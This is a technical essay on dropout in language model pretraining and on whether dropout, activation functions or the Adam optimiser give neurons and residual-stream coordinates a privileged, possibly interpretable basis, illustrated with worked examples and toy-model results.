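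Much of this work compares ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore text after a random share of its tokens is hidden. Diffusion models handle repeated data unusually well. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens, with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Dropout helped the ordinary models but did not bring them level with the diffusion model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model with MLP dropout beat the diffusion model, which averaged 48.1%. The two groups used different data, model sizes and numbers of epochs, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Both found that dropout helps an ordinary model that sees the same text around 100 times.

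Developers who repeat data may still not choose dropout, because there are several alternatives. One is weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the best weight decay for a fixed data set was 30 times the standard value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), strong weight decay gave ordinary and diffusion models nearly equal losses of 3.42 and 3.48. When Gao and colleagues compared weight decay with dropout directly, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 gave an average score of 50.0%, compared with 51.3% for MLP dropout.

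Other methods vary the data or the training steps. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, and its held-out loss began to rise after epoch 16. They reduced the lowest loss from 4.015 to 3.805 by replacing some input tokens at random, reversing some sequences, and sometimes asking the model to predict a token further ahead. Min used small batches, recombined documents into new sequences at every epoch, and applied weight decay to the embeddings. With these changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 epochs on 1 billion tokens.

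Large-scale pretraining is no longer strictly single-epoch. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes repetition as prevalent, mainly because developers include high-quality text more than once. However, a few repeats do not necessarily make dropout useful again. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for up to about four epochs did almost no harm, and the clearest benefits from dropout come from runs of a hundred epochs or more.

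### Dropping whole layers

Elhoushi and colleagues argue that large-model pretraining should bring back dropout even for text seen once, but they mean layer dropout, also known as stochastic depth. If f(x) is everything a layer adds to the residual stream x, layer dropout changes the update to

x becomes x + m f(x) / (1 − p),

where m is a single number, 0 or 1, that the program draws for a whole sequence of text. When m is 0, that sequence skips the layer. Ordinary dropout draws a separate number for every value in a vector, at every token position.

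Skipping layers is attractive mainly because it reduces the computation needed for training. A program can avoid nearly all the work of a skipped layer, whereas with ordinary dropout it computes the values first and then discards some of them.

Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 training experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. A constant dropout rate of 0.1 in every layer raised the loss at each of the three sizes where they tried it, for example from 1.953 to 1.977 in the 906-million-parameter model. The best schedule increased the rate with depth, from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last, and lowered all the rates steadily to zero by the end of training. The average rate across layers is half the maximum, and averaging over training halves it again, so a maximum of 0.6 saves 15% of the training operations.

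The results for the three largest models were as follows:

| Parameters | Maximum rate | Training operations saved | Loss without layer dropout | Loss with layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.849 | 1.836 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | No comparison run listed | 1.663 |

The headline claim of saving up to 25% at similar loss is therefore not backed by a direct comparison at 25%. Savings of 15% to 20%, with a loss within 1% of the standard model's, are better supported. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Don't Drop Dropout* reports a lower loss for the 3.9-billion-parameter model at a 20% saving, but the September 2026 version reports a slightly higher one.

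Layer dropout made a much larger difference when the researchers removed layers from a finished model. Skipping every other layer raised the loss of the standard 3.9-billion-parameter model from 1.732 to 6.446. The loss of the model trained with layer dropout rose only from 1.745 to 2.129, although its dropout rate had fallen to zero by the end of training.

### What a return of dropout would mean

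The claim that modern models are dropout-free applies only to ordinary dropout during pretraining, in models whose settings are public or can be inferred. It would still hold if layer dropout returned, but not if ordinary dropout did.

If developers revived ordinary dropout for lack of training text, its relevance to neuron-level analysis would depend on where in the network they applied it. The version that worked best for Gao and colleagues drops individual MLP neurons, as T5's did, so arguments based on dropout might fit some future models better than they fit GPT-2.

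Layer dropout would not change those arguments about single units. It multiplies a layer's entire output by one number, so it cannot favour particular coordinates over other directions in the residual stream. It also removes all the neurons in a layer together, so, like residual dropout, it does not discourage dependence between them.

Ablation is different, as the results for skipped layers show. Elhoushi and colleagues leave open whether dropping neurons or attention heads would produce similar robustness.

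Researchers would therefore need to know which kind of dropout a model was trained with, and where and when it was applied. As with BLOOM, a model's final configuration file may not record this. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend a schedule that reduces the rate to zero by the last step, so a model could have spent most of its training with some layers dropped and still be released with dropout set to zero.

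## Can dropout on its own make features line up with single coordinates?

Dropout can make a network work better in some orientations than in others, but it does not necessarily favour those that give each feature its own coordinate. Calculations for a single feature suggest that dropout favours spreading it across several coordinates. In small models, low dropout rates have tended to push features off the axes, and features have lined up with the axes only at rates of about 0.4 or more. Most language models trained with dropout used a rate of about 0.1.

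### Dropout's penalty depends on the axes

Suppose a later layer reads a vector h linearly. It multiplies each coordinate hᵢ by a set of weights wᵢ, with one weight for each output, and adds up the results. With dropout, the outputs are still right on average, but each coordinate carries noise with a variance of p/(1 − p) times hᵢ². The masks for different coordinates are independent, so dropout raises the expected squared error by

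p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ hᵢ² ‖wᵢ‖²,

where ‖wᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights from coordinate i.

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives this penalty, averaged over the training inputs, for networks with one linear hidden layer. It also points out that rotating the hidden layer changes the penalty but not the ordinary loss.

For example, suppose h = (1, 0) and a single output has weights w = (1, 0). The sum h₁²w₁² + h₂²w₂² is then 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into about (0.71, 0.71). The output without dropout is still 1, but each coordinate now contributes 0.5 × 0.5 to the sum, which falls to 0.5 and halves the penalty. Dropout breaks the rotation symmetry, but here it favours an orientation as far from the axes as possible.

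### One feature, then two

If a feature with a value of 1 has a coordinate to itself and the dropout rate p is 0.1, the readout is 0 on 10% of passes and 1.11 on the rest, so the expected squared error is p/(1 − p), or 0.111. If the feature is spread equally over two coordinates, dropout removes both on only 1% of passes. On another 18% it removes one, and the readout is 0.56. The expected squared error falls to 0.056. Spreading the feature over n coordinates reduces the error to 0.111/n.

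This advantage disappears once a second feature uses the same coordinates. Suppose the first feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so without dropout neither feature affects the other's readout. But if only the first feature is active and the dropout mask removes the second coordinate, the vector after rescaling is (0.79, 0). Both readouts are then 0.56, even though the second feature is absent. This crosstalk adds an expected error of 0.056, which equals the reduction in error from spreading.

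With a linear readout, if there are as many features as coordinates and the features are orthogonal and equally strong, the dropout penalty is the same whether the features line up with single coordinates or not, however they are rotated. Every coordinate has the same ‖wᵢ‖², so the penalty depends only on the length of h, which rotation doesn't change.

A ReLU on the output can break the tie. When the mask removes the first coordinate instead of the second, the absent feature reads −0.56, and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 0. That removes half the crosstalk:

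| Arrangement (first feature active, p = 0.1) | Error on first feature | Error on second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate each | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Both spread over two coordinates, linear readout | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Both spread over two coordinates, ReLU readout | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.083 |

With these fixed weights, the ReLU gives spreading a small advantage. Adding two more features that point in the opposite directions to the first two removes that advantage. Whichever coordinate the mask removes, one of the absent features now has a readout of 0.56, and the total is back to 0.111. So the best orientation depends on how many features the network has packed in, and we can't determine it from the penalty formula alone.

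### Unequal features and other penalties

Features usually differ in importance, and in a linear network this difference means that dropout pushes them off the axes. Mianjy and colleagues proved this for linear autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode. They showed that at any dropout rate above zero, every solution that training can settle into gives all the hidden units equally large weights, and they call such a network equalized.

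Suppose such a network has two hidden units and should multiply one feature by 3 and another by 1. If each unit handles one feature, the penalty is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. If each unit carries half of both, the network computes the same function, but the penalty is proportional to 2² + 2² = 8. Dropout therefore favours mixing. It also shrinks the multipliers. By their formula, the best values are 2.8 and 0.8 at a dropout rate of 0.1, and 2 and 0 at a rate of 0.5, where the output no longer depends on the weaker feature.

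The experiments agreed with the theory. With one feature and two hidden units, training at dropout rates equivalent to 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5 moved the weights towards one of the diagonals, the directions farthest from the axes. The weights also became equal in networks with 20 or 80 hidden units, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

A higher dropout rate strengthens this pressure but does not reverse it. If a network's features point away from the axes at low rates and line up with them at high rates, the cause must be something the linear analysis leaves out, such as the ReLU, the biases, or features that are absent from most inputs.

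Other penalties do favour the axes. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report on a similar small autoencoder, adds an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. For a feature of length 1, that sum is 1 if the feature lies on an axis and 1.41 if it is spread evenly over two coordinates, whereas spreading it this way halves its dropout penalty. The L1 penalty pushes every weight down equally hard, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes large weights up more than small ones, so the large weights grow, the small ones vanish, and each feature ends up on a single neuron.

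Even then, a neuron may not have a single meaning. Each feature tends to end up on the neuron that happened to match it best at the start, and two features can end up on the same one. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, chance would produce about five such pairs. Some of these pairs can share a neuron permanently, with opposite signs.

### The case for a single coordinate

The opposite intuition is that a feature on one coordinate is exposed to only one mask value. If it is spread over n coordinates, the probability that all of them survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. When p = 0.1, this is 90% for one coordinate, 81% for two and 35% for ten. *Superposition and dropout* suggests that this is why dropout discourages overlapping features.

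Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Dropout disturbs a feature spread over ten coordinates on 65% of passes, usually removing a tenth or a fifth of it, while it disturbs a feature on one coordinate on only 10% of passes but removes all of it. (This ignores the rescaling, which applies either way.) Squared error penalises one large mistake more than many small ones, so it is lower when the feature is spread out. If a later component could use only the exact value, a single coordinate would be better.

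Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, made the same argument for hidden neurons and counted how often networks behaved this way. They trained small networks to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes. They called a neuron a local code if its activation separated one class from all the others, with no overlap across the whole data set. For each dropout rate they trained between 220 and 310 networks:

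| Dropout rate | Mean number of local codes per network |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.9 | 73.8 |

Gale and colleagues summarise this as an increase with dropout, which is true at high rates. But the number fell slightly at a dropout rate of 0.2 and was only a little above its starting point at 0.5. With this many networks, the fall is unlikely to be chance.

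At a dropout rate of 0.9, the average network had about seven local codes per class. Copying a feature onto several neurons that do nothing else reduces the noise without creating crosstalk, which fits both intuitions. It also takes many neurons, which is feasible with ten classes but would not be in a language model with more features than neurons.

These neurons also had activation functions (mostly sigmoids, which squash each value to between 0 and 1), so their axes were already special without dropout. The experiment therefore shows that dropout changes how features use an existing privileged basis, but it doesn't show that dropout can create one.

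### Two experiments on the ReLU output model

Two forum posts have tested whether dropout can create a privileged basis where the architecture has none. Both use the small autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, known as the ReLU output model. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter hidden vector h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The vector b holds a learned offset for each output. The ReLU acts on the output, not h, so rotating h changes nothing when dropout is off. Dropout was applied to h during training.

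In the LessWrong post on dropout and privileged bases, every feature had the same importance. The features were therefore interchangeable, and any one of them could be used to measure the model's orientation. The author trained many models and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each. With two hidden coordinates and no dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle, as expected from the symmetry.

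Dropout made the directions uneven, in a way that depended on the dropout rate. When each feature was present in 20% of inputs, features pointed away from the axes at low rates and lined up with them at rates above about 0.5. The alignment surprised the author, who had expected dropout either to do little or to push features off the axes. Models with more hidden coordinates also showed alignment when features were sparse, again only above about 0.5. When features were dense, meaning present in most inputs, the effect disappeared or became much weaker.

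*superposition and dropout* studied a different question, whether dropout reduces superposition, and mostly used a dropout rate of 0.4. Its smallest models had five features of decreasing importance and two hidden coordinates. Without dropout, the model represented all five features in a regular pentagon when they were very sparse. With dropout, it represented at most four, as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions along the axes.

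Removing a coordinate from each arrangement suggests why the pentagon fails. One of the pentagon's features points along (0.95, 0.31) and a neighbour along (0, 1). If the mask removes the first coordinate, the feature becomes (0, 0.31), which lies in its neighbour's direction. The readout is then 0.31 for the neighbour and only 0.10 for the feature itself. In the other arrangement, a feature along (1, 0) vanishes when the first coordinate is removed, and no other feature appears in its place.

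Results in both posts suggest that heavy dropout can align features with the axes in a model that otherwise has no preferred orientation. Alignment appeared at a dropout rate of 0.4 in one post and only above about 0.5 in the other. The difference may come from the features, which were equally important in only one of the studies, or from the number of models examined, because many training runs can reveal a tendency that isn't visible in a few diagrams of individual models.

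As a separate check, a commenter on the LessWrong post plotted the kurtosis of the hidden vectors, which rose with the dropout rate. This supports the finding that high rates make the axes special. It is less informative about low rates, because avoiding the axes should lower the kurtosis. For example, if all the coordinates of a vector have the same magnitude, half positive and half negative, its kurtosis is 1, well below the Gaussian value of 3.

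Nobody has explained the separate regimes. The ReLU calculation above shows one advantage of placing features off the axes, but the advantage disappears when features come in opposite pairs, and the calculation does not predict a switch at 0.5. The LessWrong author also had no explanation for the weaker effect with dense features.

### Fewer features are not the same as aligned features

In both posts, dropout generally reduced superposition. It usually raised the number of dimensions per represented feature, estimated by dividing the number of hidden coordinates by the sum of the squared weights in W.

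In *superposition and dropout*, the models trained with dropout had less superposition, and this was not merely because dropout slows learning. The author stopped training a model without dropout once its performance matched the dropout model's, and it still had much more superposition. Training the dropout models for longer did not let them catch up either. At a dropout rate of 0.15, performance and superposition were both between their values at 0 and 0.4. The post does not report alignment separately for 0.15.

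There were exceptions in both studies. In the LessWrong models, low dropout rates sometimes reduced the number of dimensions per feature at some sparsity levels. In the other study, dropout seemed to produce a little superposition when features were dense and differed in importance, because the model represented the less important ones weakly instead of leaving them out.

Larger networks with ordinary hidden layers show a similar reduction. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, in which the network must say whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden activations into separate features, and measured what share pᵢ of the total activation each feature had. Their count of "effective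 features" is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

When counting effective features, two features with equal shares count as 2, but two with shares of 90% and 10% count as only 1.4. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half, with the largest drop in narrow networks. Accuracy fell too, so some of the missing features may be ones that the network needed but failed to learn.

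Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature occupies several neurons so that it can survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. They call the finding preliminary. If they are right, dropout could reduce superposition without making neurons easier to interpret, because a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has fewer features than neurons. For example, two features along the diagonals of a two-dimensional space are not in superposition, but each coordinate responds to both.

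Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout makes such mixing more likely. They treat each layer as a noisy channel. A code with no redundancy loses a fraction of its information equal to the dropout rate at every dropout layer, so after 12 layers at a rate of 0.1, only 28% is left. A code that spreads each feature over many neurons can correct the errors and, in principle, keep 90% through all 12 layers. When they trained image networks with more dropout, the activations became more redundant, with most of the variation concentrated in fewer directions.

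That result supports redundancy more than mixing. The code with one neuron per feature in Marshall and Kirchner's comparison has no spare copies, so dropout damages it. The duplicated local codes that Gale and colleagues found are also redundant, yet each neuron still represents one class.

*Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) gives a very simple example of such duplication, in networks trained to imitate a single neuron with ten inputs. With dropout, the input weights of all the hidden neurons pointed in only two directions. Without dropout, they did not group this way. The neurons trained with dropout had become copies of one another, but the directions they shared came from the task, so there was no reason to expect them to match an input axis.

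### What this implies at a rate of 0.1

The evidence for alignment is weakest at the dropout rates language models used. In the LessWrong experiments, low rates moved features away from the axes. Gale and colleagues found slightly fewer local codes at a rate of 0.2 than with no dropout. The penalty at 0.1 is only a ninth of the penalty at 0.5, so other influences on the features' orientation can more easily outweigh it.

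The two posts are informal studies of tiny autoencoders, most of which have two to five hidden coordinates in the results they describe in detail. The autoencoders were trained on synthetic data with squared error, and had no attention blocks or residual stream. A language model predicts tokens, and its later layers read the residual stream through normalisation and further nonlinear steps. *Superposition and dropout* expects the effect to be more complex in a multi-layer transformer.

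GPT-2-style residual dropout also disrupts features less than dropout in the toy models, because each mask applies to only one block's contribution. If several blocks write the same feature to one coordinate, the feature can remain there even when a mask removes one of the contributions, which weakens any pressure to move it or spread it out. The toy models are closer to the original T5, which also masked the finished residual stream, though its dropout rate was only 0.1.

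## Which arguments for a privileged neuron basis depend on dropout?

The main argument for giving MLP neurons special status does not involve dropout, and it applies to Pythia and Llama as much as to GPT-2. GPT-2's dropout never zeroes a neuron, so even for GPT-2 it is wrong to claim, as some do, that dropout singles out neurons or forces each one to be useful by itself. Dropout could single out coordinates of the residual stream in GPT-2, but not in a model trained without dropout. Even a sound argument for a privileged basis shows only that certain axes are special, not that anyone can interpret them.

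### The activation function fixes the neurons' axes

An MLP block applies its activation function f to each entry of the hidden layer separately. If we rotate the hidden layer just before f and reverse the rotation just after it, the two rotations don't cancel. The function that the network computes therefore depends on the axes along which f acts, which are the neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this by saying that the activation function "breaks the symmetry".

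An example with two neurons shows that the effect of a ReLU depends on the basis. A rotation by about 53 degrees turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). If the inputs to the two neurons are (5, −5), the ReLU replaces the −5 with 0, giving (5, 0), which rotates to (3, 4). If we rotate first, the inputs become (7, 1), and the ReLU doesn't change them because both are positive, so rotating back recovers (5, −5).

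A ReLU network computes the same function if we swap two neurons, or if we double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. These changes only relabel or rescale the axes, without mixing them.

GPT-2 and Pythia use a smoother function, GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. For inputs of (1, −1), applying GELU and then rotating gives (0.63, 0.58), while rotating and then applying GELU gives (1.29, 0.12).

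How strongly GELU privileges the neuron basis depends on its inputs. Near zero, GELU(x) is roughly x/2 + 0.4x², and at x = 0.1 the squared term is only 8% of the linear term. The linear term just halves the input vector, which has the same effect in any basis, so a layer whose inputs all stayed near zero would hardly have a privileged basis. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* accordingly treats privilege as a spectrum.

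Llama's MLP blocks are gated. They multiply the stream x by two matrices, G and U, and combine the results entry by entry:

a = f(Gx) ⊙ (Ux), and then x becomes x + Va.

A neuron is now one entry of the product a. The function f is the SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, but the product would fix the axes even without f. For example, if both vectors are (1, 0), their product is (1, 0), which rotates to (0.6, 0.8). If we rotate both vectors first, their product is (0.36, 0.64). Gating does let us flip the signs of a neuron's row in U and its column in V without changing what the network computes, so the sign of the neuron's value is arbitrary.

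None of these calculations involves training, so they hold whether or not a model's developers used dropout. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) also provides some experimental support, finding that representations tend to align with the axes that the activation function privileges, even when those are not the standard ones.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units with which Llama 3.1 8B could still match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They kept the units that seemed most important and replaced the rest with their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. They suggest this is because the neurons' axes are privileged and the output's are not. The experiment doesn't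 test that explanation directly, but it shows that neurons can be much better units than output coordinates in a model that was probably trained without dropout.

Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of GPT-2 replications. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity matched it best. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of those models' neurons, which is roughly equivalent to rotating the basis. If the neuron basis were arbitrary, the mixtures should match about as well as the neurons do.

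In GPT-2 medium, 1.23% of neurons had an average correlation with their best-matching neurons that exceeded the average for the mixtures by more than 0.5. The figure was 1.26% in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These models differ in more than dropout, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. But the Pythia model was trained without dropout and still has neurons that stand out from a rotated basis.

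### Does dropout privilege the neurons as well?

Dropout can also privilege the neuron basis if it zeroes individual neurons during training, because a rotation changes what each mask removes. This argument holds for the original T5, which applies dropout to the hidden layer, although T5's ReLU already privileges the same basis. Privileging the basis does not necessarily align features with neurons. In toy models, low dropout rates tended to push features off the neuron axes.

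For GPT-2 the reasoning fails at its first step, because residual dropout masks the block's output, Va. To isolate the effect of dropout, imagine a hidden layer with no activation function, so that nothing else fixes its axes. Rotating this layer turns a into Ra, and we compensate by changing V to VRᵀ. With any mask m, the block then adds

m ⊙ (VRᵀRa) / (1 − p) = m ⊙ (Va) / (1 − p),

exactly as before. GPT-2's dropout therefore has no preference between orientations of the hidden layer. If the mask acted on the neurons, the block would add VRᵀ(m ⊙ Ra) / (1 − p), which is generally different from V(m ⊙ a) / (1 − p), because the mask comes between the two rotations and stops them from cancelling.

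In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the neuron basis is privileged because of how the MLP block computes, not because of dropout. Training Pythia and Llama without dropout therefore did not remove that privilege.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

The corresponding argument about the residual stream is stronger, because the architecture barely favours any basis there and GPT-2-style dropout masks individual coordinates. Training with dropout may therefore favour some orientations of the stream over others.

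Those premises hold for GPT-2 if it kept GPT-1's dropout settings, as it probably did. They support only the modest conclusion that dropout could make the coordinates special in some way. Elhage and colleagues calculate that if the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, a large feature should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 3.6% in GPT-2 small, where d is 768. Dropout might concentrate features on fewer coordinates than chance would, or spread them more evenly. Either would count as a privileged basis, but only concentration would encourage a researcher to study coordinates one at a time.

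With no dropout, p is zero, so every mask entry and the scaling factor are 1. The operation then leaves every vector unchanged in any orientation, so this argument cannot apply to a model trained without dropout. If such a model has special coordinates anyway, they must come from something else, and Elhage and colleagues suspect the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. GPT-2's training has the same possible cause, so special coordinates in GPT-2 would not be evidence that dropout produced them. Such evidence would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

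### Does masking coordinates make each neuron useful alone?

According to the co-adaptation argument, a unit must learn something useful by itself because dropout may remove any of the other units it works with. This argument concerns what units learn rather than which axes are special. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) gives a typical short version, in which dropout encourages robustness by "forcing redundancy and preventing over-reliance on specific units".

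GPT-2's dropout removes coordinates, so the question is whether this puts similar pressure on neurons indirectly. A neuron adds its value times one fixed vector to the stream, which leads Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, to treat it as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. If the neuron's value is aⱼ and its column of V is vⱼ, residual dropout changes its contribution from aⱼvⱼ to

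aⱼ (m ⊙ vⱼ) / (1 − p).

In GPT-2 small, vⱼ has 768 entries. Suppose they are all equal in magnitude, and a later component reads the residual stream exactly along vⱼ. At a rate of 0.1, residual dropout adds noise to the neuron's contribution to this reading, with a standard deviation of √(0.111/768), or about 1.2% of the contribution. Dropout on the neurons themselves at the same rate would raise the standard deviation to 33% and remove the contribution completely on one pass in ten. Residual dropout would remove it completely only if the mask zeroed all 768 coordinates, which has a probability of 10⁻⁷⁶⁸.

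Residual dropout adds noise with about a third of the norm of the neuron's contribution, the same ratio as for a single coordinate. But this noise is spread over hundreds of directions, so a component that reads only one of them picks up very little of it.

The other neurons in the block make the reading noisier. If the block's whole output is ten times as long as this neuron's contribution and spread just as evenly, the noise could reach about 12% of that contribution. This noise doesn't support the co-adaptation argument, because it depends only on the sum of what the neurons write, whether one neuron produces that sum alone or twenty produce it by correcting one another's mistakes. Becoming independent of its partners would therefore not protect a neuron from the mask.

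If a neuron wrote almost entirely to one coordinate, the mask would remove nearly all of its contribution on 10% of passes. But it would also remove everything the rest of the block wrote to that coordinate. Training with this mask would therefore favour a backup for the neuron in another block, but would not favour making the neuron less dependent on its neighbours.

Dropout's pressure between blocks is also weaker than the 18% failure rate for single-coordinate corrections suggests. If one block's error and a later block's correction are both spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the correction almost always works. A component reading in that direction is left with noise whose standard deviation is about 1.7% of the correction.

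The argument is stronger where dropout acts on the neurons, as in T5, but it depends heavily on the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, a group of five neurons survives intact on 59% of passes (0.9⁵), compared with 3% at the rate of 0.5 that Srivastava and colleagues used in their digit networks. Small groups of neurons that rely on one another could therefore still be useful in T5. The results in image models are also mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that dropout made neurons more specific to particular classes, and so clearer, but did not strongly affect ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

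### A privileged basis need not be interpretable

None of these arguments shows that neurons are interpretable. Nanda's explainer distinguishes a privileged basis, whose coordinates have some meaning that coordinates along arbitrary axes would lack, from an interpretable basis, in which each direction corresponds to a feature that people can understand.

A network can have privileged axes and still mix features on them. Suppose A and B are unrelated features, each either 0 or 1, and a later layer must compute whether exactly one of them is present. One neuron computes ReLU(A + B), another computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and the later layer subtracts twice the second value from the first, which gives the right answer in every case. The ReLU makes both neurons' axes privileged, but the first neuron outputs 1 when either feature is present alone, so we can't tell from that value which one it is.

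A representation can also have meaningful directions without a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, have no privileged basis, but researchers have found a gender direction in them by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a privileged basis as "a minimal condition" for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Without one, a coordinate is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction.

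An experiment in *Softmax Linear Units* separates the two properties in language models. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with x · softmax(x), so each entry of the hidden layer shrinks as the others grow. The new function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which penalises features spread over many neurons.

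In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons with the new function, up from 35%. Both kinds of model had a privileged neuron basis, so that alone can't explain the difference. The gain was smaller in the largest models, and there was evidence that the new function made some features that did not line up with neurons harder to find. Elhage and colleagues had expected some such drawback. A privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons, but the benefit of representing more features than there are neurons can outweigh that.

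A claim that neurons are interpretable therefore needs evidence about the neurons themselves. For example, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short written descriptions could predict when neurons in a Qwen model would fire. It still found some polysemantic neurons, which had several unrelated roles.

The table below assumes that GPT-2 used GPT-1's dropout settings and that Llama used no dropout, as the record suggests.

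| Argument | Place in the network | GPT-2 | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry operations privilege neurons | MLP hidden layer | Applies (GELU) | Applies (GELU) | Applies (SiLU and gating) |
| Dropout privileges neurons | MLP hidden layer | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Dropout privileges coordinates | Residual stream | Could apply | Cannot apply | Cannot apply |
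| Dropout makes each neuron useful alone | MLP hidden layer | Does not apply within a layer; very weak between layers | Cannot apply | Cannot apply |

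## Why do single residual-stream coordinates still stand out without dropout?

A few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest, even in models such as Pythia, which EleutherAI trained without dropout. The main reason appears to be the optimiser. Most developers train language models with a version of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats the coordinates differently from other directions. BERT also came to depend on these outlier coordinates, even though it was trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1.

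### A few very large coordinates

Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run large models at low precision, found that certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This is unexpected because a transformer computes almost the same function however we rotate its residual stream, so we would expect a large feature to be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

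In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues investigated why some coordinates stand out. They ran a 200-million-parameter model, whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier in a given layer if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 there. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, roughly 2% to 5% of the total.

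The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which should be about 3 if features point in random directions. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw 1,280 independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the vector to length 1, so its coordinates are roughly Gaussian.

A single outlier can raise kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates look like a standard Gaussian sample and the last has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian.

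### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, because it is the one notable operation in a standard transformer that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of the model with a form of RMSNorm that does not depend on them. That model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Rounding errors were another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features on different coordinates. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, but rounding could still matter during training.

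To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every block applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back, so all the blocks shared one set of axes that differed from the stream's own. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation, so no two blocks shared axes.

| Model | Kurtosis along the stream's axes | Kurtosis along the blocks' axes |
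|---|---|---|
| Standard | Far above 3 | Far above 3 (the same axes) |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the standard model |
| Separate rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

All three models reached essentially the same loss, although the separate rotations should have made training worse if transformers needed special coordinates to limit rounding errors. The outliers appeared along the axes in which the blocks compute, and they almost disappeared when the blocks had no axes in common. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has only a small effect, and that large outliers arise when all the layers add to them along the same axes.

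### How Adam can favour coordinates

Adam depends on the axes in which the program stores the weights. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

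Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). On the first step, m/√v is the sign of each entry, so Adam moves the weights along (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by about 53 degrees, the gradient becomes (3, 4) and Adam moves along (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.4, −0.2), which is longer and points in a different direction. SGD would take the same step with or without the rotation.

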